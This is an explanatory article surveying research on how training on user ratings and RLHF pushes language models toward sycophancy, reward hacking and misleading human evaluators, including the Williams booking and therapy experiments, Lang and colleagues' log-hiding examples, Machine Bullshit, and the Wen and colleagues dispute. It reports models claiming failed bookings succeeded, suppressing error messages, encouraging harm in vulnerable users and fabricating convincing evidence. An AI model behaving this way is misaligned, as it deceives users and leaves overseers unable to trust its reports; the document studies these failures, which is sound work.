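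The A/B test was a poor check on this problem. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well on all of these. The testers' impressions came from a different source, which is a reason to take them seriously when they conflict with the test results.

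The incident shows that a model trained partly on user ratings became noticeably more sycophantic and still passed the usual checks. It is weaker evidence that the ratings caused the increase, because so much else changed at the same time.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of user ratings by training a model mainly on them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and simulated the users with other language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

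| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy talk | Support for something harmful the user wants to do, such as taking drugs or stealing | To encourage the user and leave out the risks |
| Booking assistance | Good news about a booking, although the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | A reply after the user has tried something harmful and enjoyed it | To nudge undecided users toward trying it |
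| Political questions | Agreement with the user's view | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Williams and colleagues trained the model in repeated rounds with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method inspired by a theory by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about how people weigh gains and losses. KTO uses single answers marked good or bad, and needs neither pairs of answers nor a separate reward model. It makes the good answers more probable and the bad ones less probable than they were under a reference copy of the model. In each round, the current model talked with simulated users, the researchers marked conversations with especially high ratings as good and those with especially low ratings as bad, and KTO updated the model for the next round.

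Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. This surprised the researchers, because KTO can only reinforce replies the model produces, and the original model rarely produced harmful ones outside the action-advice setting. Apparently, small differences between acceptable replies were enough to start the shift toward harmful behavior. The researchers saw the same pattern in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters and in early tests with a different training method.

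When users see only part of a model's work, their ratings can teach it to hide failures. The booking assistant could see that the booking tool had returned an error, but the user could not. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead raised doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York, or kept asking for details as if it had not tried to book anything. A real user would eventually discover the lie, but only after giving the rating.

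### Targeting a vulnerable minority

In these first experiments, every user rewarded harmful behavior. That is least realistic in the therapy setting, where many people would prefer an honest answer to encouragement, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. One group had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement. The other users had descriptions that implied independence, and they gave sensible ratings.

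The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in vulnerable users while giving other users appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. The description of a user did not have to mention gullibility, as any detail that distinguished the two groups was enough.

The sensible majority could not prevent this, because a model can learn to respond differently to different kinds of prompts. Suppose the reward for encouragement is +1 with vulnerable users and −1 with everyone else, and 2% of users are vulnerable. If the model cannot tell the two groups apart, the average reward for encouragement is −0.96, and training removes it. If a few words in the conversation identify the vulnerable users, the reward is +1 whenever those words appear. A larger majority of sensible users makes the vulnerable cases rarer in training but does not change which reply gets the higher reward in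 those cases.

Williams and colleagues also had a model write out its reasoning before replying. Vulnerable users made up 10% of the users it was trained with. The model almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, and its reasoning often showed a willingness to manipulate the user for that supposed benefit. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the way people find reasons for what they already want to do. They draw no firm conclusion about the model's intentions, because the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

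### Why safety data and AI judges did not solve the problem

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce harmful behavior by mixing examples of safe behavior, from hh-rlhf and a second safety dataset, into each round of KTO. This had little effect in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training examples. Most of the safety examples probably had little to do with the situations in which encouraging harm was rewarded.

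The researchers also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that followed written principles, one that rated harm on a five-point scale, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of bad behavior. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. The judge removed the obvious lies but let through these subtler replies, which still avoided a bad rating. This behavior would be harder to notice in the finished model's conversations than a false confirmation.

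Filtering also failed in therapy talk and political questions, even though the judge removed most of the problematic conversations. The remaining training data consisted largely of borderline cases that the judge had labeled harmless, but the model still learned to produce harmful replies consistently. It seems to have generalized from the borderline cases to worse ones.

Standard tests missed much of this. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two of the sycophancy tests that Sharma and colleagues published in 2023, and on a test for toxic language. Training often had no effect on the scores, even when every user rewarded harmful behavior. When only 2% of therapy users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. General tests contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful behavior, so the model doesn't show it. Continued safety training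 improved the scores but didn't remove the harm in the therapy setting, which could give developers false confidence.

Having a language model check conversations from the training situations for harm worked better, at least for therapy talk and politics, but it could miss the subtler behavior in booking and advice. Usually only the developer can run this check, because outsiders do not know which situations were used in training.

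### How much the simulation matters

All the ratings in these experiments came from simulated users, which the researchers set up to reward harmful replies. The results therefore don't measure how often real users would reward such replies. They show that a model easily learns to give harmful replies when a common kind of training rewards them, and that it then gives them selectively.

Williams and colleagues accept that their action-advice setting is unrealistic and that the ratings do not represent real users in every setting. They argue that their results still matter if a small minority of people rate this way, and the 2% experiment supports this. But they tested such small minorities only in the therapy setting, where the users' background descriptions distinguished the groups. Real vulnerable users may be harder to recognize. A developer would also normally combine user ratings with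 other rewards, as OpenAI did, and these might penalize the worst replies.

The booking results depend less on unusual users, because anyone who cannot see an error message might thank an assistant for a booking that does not exist. Testing this on real people would mean repeatedly releasing a model that deceives them, and running the therapy experiment on real people would mean encouraging some of them to harm themselves. Williams and colleagues mention such ethical problems, along with cost, as reasons for using simulations.

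### What real users reward

Meta has trained models on real reactions in a setting with lower stakes. Han and colleagues took a million messages from the company's chatbot, a tenth of which had received a heart, and trained a reward model to predict whether a user would leave one. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They rewarded all three for helpfulness and safety, based on annotators' judgments, and two of them for predicted hearts as well. The researchers tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

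| | No reward for hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heart-trained models became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The models also tried to end conversations. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive a heart, because users often gave a heart when a conversation ended well. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the model without the extra reward.

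This is reward hacking with real users' ratings, but not sycophancy about facts. Han and colleagues did not measure whether their models confirmed false beliefs more often, though they found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from nonfactual answers, so it would do little to discourage pleasant falsehoods. Another reward would have to discourage them, much as OpenAI had relied on its primary reward signal.

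Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) were more cautious about user ratings in *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's later work on social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They decided that models predicting a thumbs-up, or whether the user will continue the conversation, were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning. Users often skipped the thumbs-up after a useful clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so the thumbs-up model favored long answers over questions. They also tended to give it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. This looks closer to the "bye" problem than to agreement with a false belief, though Nie and colleagues compare it to ChatGPT's sycophancy.

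They also found that a prediction could reflect a user's good mood earlier in the conversation instead of the quality of the last answer. They ultimately used the predictions only to help choose examples for supervised fine-tuning, and for direct reinforcement learning they used a reward model based on trained annotators' preferences. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) instead predicts several user behaviors over different periods, which makes it easier to notice when training exploits one of them.

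Real ratings also suggest that people sometimes approve of answers that could mislead them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, or to hand over moral judgments and personal decisions to the model. In some of these, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. Severe cases were rare. Even the most common kind, which concerned false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

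Some users later regretted what they had done. A few had sent personal messages that Claude wrote for them, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me". *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a summary of the research, reports that people tend to view these exchanges favorably in the moment but rate some of them poorly. A reward based on the immediate thumbs-up would miss later regret.

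The higher approval rate does not prove that users liked the risky content itself. People who leave ratings may differ from those who don't, and a conversation about a relationship may attract more thumbs-ups than one about a spreadsheet, whatever the model says. Removing user ratings may not solve the problem either. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also used invented prompts to test a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the riskier answer higher.

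## Why a polished but unsupported answer can earn more reward than an honest one

Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to claim success because its users could not see the error message. Even an annotator who sees everything may have only minutes for an answer that would take an hour to check. The argument that RLHF rewards convincing falsehoods starts from this limit and has four premises:

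- Raters cannot check everything in an answer.
- Where they do not check, they go by fluency, confidence and apparent evidence, such as figures or worked steps.
- A model can produce all of these without being right.
- Training makes whatever raters approve more common.

How many errors raters miss and how much they rely on tone are empirical questions. Hosking and colleagues found that crowd-workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers, which supports both premises about raters. Models can clearly write fluent falsehoods, but how much easier this is than answering correctly depends on the task. The premise about training follows from the mathematics of reweighting if the starting policy sometimes produces fluent falsehoods and the reward model has learned the raters' habits. Whether a real training run meets these conditions is also an empirical question.

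*The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that models learn to produce what looks like knowledge because raters mark down admissions of doubt. It relies on earlier research for its claims about how raters choose.

### When bluffing pays

Suppose a model answers every question confidently and is right 40% of the time. The rater approves all the correct answers and catches half of the errors. Out of 100 answers, the rater approves 40 that are right and 30 that are wrong, or 70%. If the rater approves "I don't know" half the time, the model gets more reward for bluffing than for admitting that it doesn't know.

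If *a* is the model's accuracy and *c* the share of errors that the rater catches, a confident answer wins approval with probability

$$a + (1-a)(1-c) = 1 - (1-a)\,c$$

Bluffing pays as long as this is higher than *h*, the approval rate for "I don't know", which means that

$$c < \frac{1-h}{1-a}$$

Here the limit is 0.5/0.6, so bluffing earns more reward than saying "I don't know" unless raters catch more than about 83% of errors. The 50% approval rate for "I don't know" may also be too high, since refusals lowered scores more than any other fault in Hosking and colleagues' study. If the rate were only 20%, bluffing would earn more reward even if raters caught every error.

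If raters catch half of all errors and approve "I don't know" half the time, they approve a wrong answer as often as an admission of doubt. A model therefore never earns more reward by admitting doubt than by bluffing, even if it knows which questions it is unsure about and admits doubt only on those.

Approval can also rise without any gain in accuracy:

| | Accuracy | Errors caught | Approval |
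| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Errors become harder to spot | 40% | 30% | 82% |
| Model becomes more accurate | 64% | 50% | 82% |

Making errors harder to spot raises approval as much as answering 24 more out of every 100 questions correctly. A model probably can't learn many new facts from approval ratings, but it can easily learn to change its tone and how it presents evidence.

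If raters catch a false "Yes" to "Is 2,047 prime?" less often when it comes with a list of real primes, training makes the version with the list more common. This can happen without any intent to deceive, even if the model has no information that the answer is false or that a person will judge it.

### What the evaluator cannot see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally analyzes what happens when an evaluator sees only part of what a model did. The evaluator might read a log file, form a belief about the events behind it, and judge the model by the expected value of those events. Standard RLHF treats this judgment as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it learns how good the model's behavior appears.

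For any course of events, the overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the reverse. Averaged over everything a policy π does, these errors connect its apparent value to its true value:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference, here the policy with the highest true value:

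- **Deceptive inflation** means that the policy has a larger overestimation error and a higher apparent value.
- **Overjustification** means that the policy has a smaller underestimation error but a lower true value. It gives up something of real value to make a better impression.

They prove that if RLHF's best policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not appear to be the best, then RLHF's policy must show at least one of these failures. This follows from the equation above because RLHF's policy has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the truly best policy. It must therefore have a larger overestimation error, a smaller underestimation error, or both.

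One example of deceptive inflation is an assistant that installs software for a user. A graphics driver is worth 1 point to the user. CUDA, which lets programs run on the graphics card, adds 10 points if it installs correctly and subtracts 5 if it fails, with an even chance of each. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts 1 more point.

Suppose the log confirms that the driver was installed but does not mention CUDA. The evaluator thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped after the driver, worth 1 point, or hid a failure, worth −5. The log therefore appears to be worth −2, which is better than the −4 for a failure reported openly. RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors because doing so has an apparent value of 4.5, compared with 3.5 for honest logging, even though the true value of hiding errors is 3.0 and that of honest logging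 is still 3.5.

A suspicious evaluator can prevent this. If the evaluator is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure, honest logging wins. (The match with the figure for bluffing is a coincidence.)

Suspicion can also cause overjustification. Suppose the assistant has installed Python, worth 1 point, and can now try to install NumPy, a mathematics library. Installing NumPy adds 5 points if it works and subtracts 1 if it fails, and the two outcomes are again equally likely. A successful installation normally produces no message. The assistant can produce a detailed log that proves success, but the user loses 1 point by having to read it.

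| | True value | Apparent value, suspicious evaluator | Apparent value, trusting evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Install quietly | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Install with a detailed log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Do not try | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

The suspicious evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that silence means success, so RLHF trains the agent to produce the detailed log, which the user does not want. The trusting evaluator puts that chance at 90%, so RLHF trains the agent to skip the installation and take credit for it anyway. Neither evaluator's feedback leads the agent to install quietly, which is the best choice.

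Lang and colleagues ran both examples with simulated evaluators. The assistant changed its behavior exactly where they predicted for CUDA and in all but four cases for NumPy. The examples are deliberately tiny models of the problem, and the theory assumes unlimited comparisons and evaluators who weigh the possibilities consistently but do not know the policy they are judging. An ideal reasoner who knew the policy would judge its average value correctly, so evaluators who learn a model's habits might be harder to mislead.

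Building the evaluator's beliefs into reward learning led to the best policy in three of four test cases. But comparisons can still leave some of the evaluator's preferences unknown. For example, a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not messages were suppressed, so the evaluator's choices cannot show how much they would mind the suppression.

### Claims about products the buyer cannot inspect

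Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a case where users could check almost none of what an assistant told them. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without regard for its truth. In their simulated shop, an assistant has a list of each product's features, but the customer sees only the price and asks about one feature. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about that feature in the cheapest product, which gave 3,600 scenarios.

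They compared two Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The trained models came from an earlier project, *RLHS* (2025). The table shows how often each model claimed that the product had the feature:

| Assistant's information | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product has the feature | 76.5% | 94.5% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
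| Not stated | 22.3% | 79.1% | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 18.8% | 70.9% | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In one example, a customer wants a television with an OLED display. Before RLHF, the assistant replied that the list did not give the panel type for two of the sets. After RLHF, it suggested that these two could have deeper blacks and more vibrant colors.

To find out whether the models had lost track of the facts, Liang and colleagues also asked them multiple-choice questions and treated the probability of the answer as the model's internal belief. Their Bullshit Index is

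$$\text{BI} = 1 - \left|\,r(p, y)\,\right|$$

where *r* is the correlation between the belief *p* that a statement is true and the claim *y*, which is 1 if the model says it is true and 0 if it says it is false. An index near 1 means that claims have little to do with beliefs. A consistent liar would score near 0, because its claims depend on its beliefs in reverse. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF, while the beliefs themselves changed much less than the claims did. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, and not more confused about it.

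In one study, RLHF made four kinds of misleading language more common: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). Paltering increased most, by 57.8%, and its harm to people's purchases nearly doubled. Yet evaluators gave more than 80% of the trained model's answers the highest rating.

The figures for explicit claims are stronger evidence than those for style, because a language model labeled the style of each answer, and people doing the same task barely agreed with one another (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The increases were much smaller outside the shop, at about 8% to 10% in a wider set of advice and sales scenarios and 4% to 10% on political questions. The shop results show what can happen when the assistant has a reason to please and the customer can't check its claims. Ordinary RLHF, in which annotators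 check some claims, may have a weaker effect.

### Confidence after training

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Base models are usually well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where confidence is the probability the model gives to its chosen option. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2 also changed its answers more than the base model did when researchers reworded a question.

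Other parts of training contribute to this. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites an earlier analysis that found instruction tuning and synthetic data to be the main causes. The chat format also contributes. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models are significantly more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it comes from a user.

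In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models encourage overconfidence. They took answers from a standard test for reward models and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. When the same answer appeared with both, the reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence version, even if the test marked that answer as the worse of a pair. Language models trained with PPO or direct preference optimization also mostly reported high confidence, while the same models before that training gave a wider range of scores.

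The effect on calibration is less clear. Leng and colleagues say ordinary PPO worsens it, but in their results for Llama 3 8B, calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. On grade-school math problems with written reasoning, it fell from 44 to 26 percentage points as accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. The model stated almost full confidence in nearly every answer before and after PPO, so the error fell because more answers were right. For Mistral 7B answering without reasoning, the error rose on five of six tests, but by less than 2 points.

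*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on the same data, using a small Qwen model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning restored good calibration. More reinforcement learning raised accuracy, but the model's confidence predicted its errors about as poorly as before. The training questions came from benchmarks with known answers, so a human preference for confidence is unlikely to explain this result.

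### Guessing without a human rater

Kalai and colleagues explain confident falsehoods without relying on human raters. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. In the bluffing example, this corresponds to a grader who catches every error but never approves "I don't know".

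Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine grade this way. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer containing invented details. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning with automatic checks typically applies the same rule as the nine benchmarks. It also cites evidence that reasoning models often commit to a definite answer even when their written reasoning expresses doubt.

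Some of the guesses come from pretraining. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but right-or-wrong grading discourages this.

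This explains why a model guesses, but not why its errors would become harder to spot, since a grader with an answer key gives a false answer no credit for polish. It also doesn't fit the shop experiment well, because the assistants often claimed a feature that was missing according to their own information. Limited checking explains both of those results, but it cannot explain why a model trained only against an answer key would bluff. A model trained with both kinds of reward could be under both pressures. Kalai and colleagues support their explanation with proofs and the survey of benchmarks, but they do not train a model under a different scoring rule to see whether it guesses less.

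"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a confidence target *t*, then give one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know", and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above *t*. With a target of 90%, for example, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

Penalizing errors to discourage guessing works less well with human raters, who can penalize only the errors they notice. Suppose raters give one point to any answer that seems right, deduct 9 for each error they catch, and give zero for abstaining. If they catch half the errors, answering earns more on average than abstaining whenever the model is more than 80% confident. If they catch a tenth, answering earns more at any confidence above zero. Changing the penalty can therefore correct the incentive to guess when raters check well, but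 it cannot fully make up for poor checking.

### Where errors are easy to catch

The formula that shows why bluffing can be rewarded also shows when RLHF rewards accuracy. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raises approval by *c* points, so if raters catch 95% of errors, approval rises almost as much as accuracy does. At that rate, the bluffing model in the original example would win approval only 43% of the time, less often than it would by saying "I don't know".

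There is evidence that RLHF can improve accuracy. InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 on common misconceptions, which an informed rater can often recognize. Kalai and colleagues credit RLHF and related methods with reducing misconceptions and conspiracy theories. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of their argument published in *Nature*, lists RLHF among the effective remedies for hallucination. PPO also generally raised accuracy in Leng and colleagues' experiments.

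Most tasks allow some errors that are easy to catch and others that are hard to catch. Suppose that 60 answers in 100 are wrong, 30 obviously and 30 subtly, and that raters catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Training will reduce the obvious errors. If those 30 answers all become correct, accuracy rises to 70% and approval to 97%. If they all become subtly wrong instead, accuracy stays at 40%, but approval still rises to 94%.

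Correct answers earn slightly more reward than wrong answers with hidden errors, so training encourages a model to give correct answers when it can easily find them. When it cannot, hiding the errors earns nearly as much. Approval ratings alone hardly distinguish the two kinds of answer, so Wen and colleagues also measured how often human evaluators accepted wrong answers before and after RLHF.

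## The experiment on misleading human evaluators and the dispute over it

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to spot. In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, they reported that people accepted far more of a model's wrong answers after RLHF than before. In December 2025, a team trying to extend the work reported that the original training code had left out most of the relevant text from the model's input and all of it from the reward model's. The two teams still disagree about what the experiment shows.

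### Intended and unintended sophistry

Researchers had produced misleading models before, but mostly by building in the behavior they wanted to study, which Wen and colleagues call intended sophistry. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, needed persuasive arguments for misconceptions, so they told a model to deceive people subtly. In a 2024 study of "sleeper agents", Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Denison and colleagues, also in 2024, used rewards they had designed to be exploitable. These results leave open whether ordinary training would have the same effect.

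Sophistry counts as unintended only if nobody chose the rewards, training data or prompts in order to produce it. It must also mislead people. Many systems exploit a reward without fooling anyone. For example, a program trained to play a boat-racing game circled and hit the same target over and over, and a summarizer rewarded for a high score on an automatic measure wrote summaries that people could barely read.

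Convincing errors should be harder for a model to learn because its training uses only the automatic score, and whatever it learns from that score has to carry over to human evaluators who took no part in training.

### The tasks, the rewards and the evaluators

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks for which they could measure correctness separately from human approval. The first used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages averaging nearly 4,000 words. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined the right answers. The researchers kept two options per question, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it.

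The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

For the reading questions, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on 531 examples of answers with arguments. For programming, they fine-tuned Deepseek-Coder-7B on about 2,100 solutions. They then used PPO to optimize the models against three training rewards, two for reading and one for programming.

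For the reading task, the general reward model was trained on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The task-specific one was trained on about 8,500 human judgments of answers with arguments, which Khan and colleagues had collected for a 2024 study of debates between AI models.

The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest APPS tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, which was almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63) and higher than the correlation between true correctness and their verdicts (0.49).

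People then judged outputs for 250 questions per setting, without knowing whether each output came from before or after RLHF. In the reading task, 35 native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per question and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody judged the same question twice.

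The researchers originally hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming. After a trial round, they dropped those who did badly, including some who blindly agreed with the model, so the remaining evaluators were probably harder to fool than the original group.

### Higher approval without more correct answers

Evaluators stated their confidence that an output was correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval. The table shows the results before and after RLHF.

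| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness rose little or not at all. With the general reward, it fell from about 52% to about 50%, the score expected from guessing between two options.

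The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judged correct. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 in each setting. With one verdict per output, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, so increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

Evaluators who became equally more lenient toward right and wrong answers would have a higher false positive rate, but if half the answers were wrong, their overall error rate would not change, because they would accept as many additional correct answers as wrong ones. With the task-specific reward, the error rate rose by almost 16 percentage points, while approval rose by only 6. If about half the answers were correct both before and after training, these figures imply that approval of wrong answers rose by about 22 points and approval of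 correct ones fell by about 10. After training, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

RLHF also affected how sure the evaluators were of their mistakes. On the reading questions, they more often accepted a wrong answer with 100% confidence. On the programming problems, they made most of the additional mistaken approvals with 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard.

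### How the wrong answers came to convince people

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence it invented afterwards was more convincing. When asked about redirecting funds toward open-access journals, it wrongly answered both times that this would increase publishers' funds. Before RLHF, it supported this answer with loosely connected claims about costs and fees. Afterwards, it offered quotations with precise sums for the benefit to the British and American economies, which Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated evidence. Even if the quotations were genuine, gains to a national economy would not show that publishers earn more. One evaluator nevertheless wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

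In other cases, the model quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, so an evaluator who checked the quotation would find it there. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. After RLHF, it defended the same option throughout, and its mistakes about cause and effect were subtler.

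Wrong programs changed in a similar way. Before RLHF, they typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards they could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed 26.8% of the APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the one written before. The earlier program had a clear structure, so evaluators could easily find the mistake. The later one used nested loops and conditions that were hard to follow, so the evaluator relied on their own tests, and the program passed them all.

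Measurements of the code support this account. After RLHF, the model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complex control flow. The model also made fewer of the errors that evaluators often looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

The model was rewarded in training for passing two easy tests, so it isn't surprising that it got better at passing easy tests. The improvement also carried over to tests the evaluators wrote themselves, which is the experiment's new finding.

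### Checks on the result

A few unusually gullible evaluators could have produced the increases, so Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate before and after RLHF. The rate rose for 76% of evaluators with the general reward, 71% with the task-specific reward and 90% in programming. The average increase was statistically significant in all three settings, though barely so in programming (*p* = 0.049), which had 10 evaluators.

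Less careful checking does not explain the results either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions. On programs written after RLHF, they spent slightly longer (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

In the most informative check, the researchers trained the models on true correctness as a control. People judged these models on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, which suggests that the PPO implementation worked. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On the reading questions, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure". These results suggest that the choice of reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the more convincing errors.

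Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong outputs with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, where chance is 50%, at identifying the sleeper agents' flawed programs. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF. They conclude that a method that detects intended sophistry may not detect the unintended kind.

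*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which calls the study the closest earlier result to its own, interprets the failed probe more narrowly. A detector trained on one task failed to transfer to another, but the model may still contain some internal sign that an answer is invented. The model may also have had no information that its program was wrong, in which case a probe would have no hidden knowledge to find.

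### What the training code left out

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge the realism of the training. The first version of their critique appeared on December 1, 2025, and another followed in the ICLR 2026 blog track. They accept that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but doubt whether this experiment shows how much misleading behavior that incentive produces in standard RLHF with annotators.

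The critics had planned to build on the original work by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. They first reran the published code for the reading task with the general reward. As in the original, the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The fine-tuned starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B on 88.5% of questions. The critics searched the code for an explanation and found two problems.

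The first was that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the policy, although Llama 2 can take up to 4,096. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories. It classified the shortened version as missing information needed for the answer in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. This is one model's estimate, but GPT-4o answered correctly more than 90% of the time when given the full story.

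If these figures are right, a policy that answered every remaining validation question correctly and guessed on the others would score only about 57%. The original model started at about 52%, so it had little room to improve by reading more carefully.

The second problem was that both reward models scored arguments during PPO given only the question and the two options, without any of the story. The task-specific reward model had also learned from human judgments without the story. It could learn which kinds of argument tended to accompany correct answers, but it could not check whether a quotation was real.

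Chandna and colleagues say the paper never mentions these choices. A table in its appendix does omit the passage from the list of training inputs, but a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

The policy usually could not find the correct answer, and the reward model could not recognize it, which together removed most of the reward for being right. The task required the policy to choose an option, so it could not abstain, but it could still raise its score by arguing more persuasively.

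The problems in the programming task were smaller. The code cut off roughly 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model. They think it plausible that these limits contributed to the result but would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of it.

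### The rerun with full stories

Chandna and colleagues then retrained the reading model with the general reward and three main changes. They switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can take much longer texts, and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also rewrote the prompts, requiring the policy to reason before choosing an answer and telling the reward model to weigh the evidence and distrust any quotation that did not match the story word for word.

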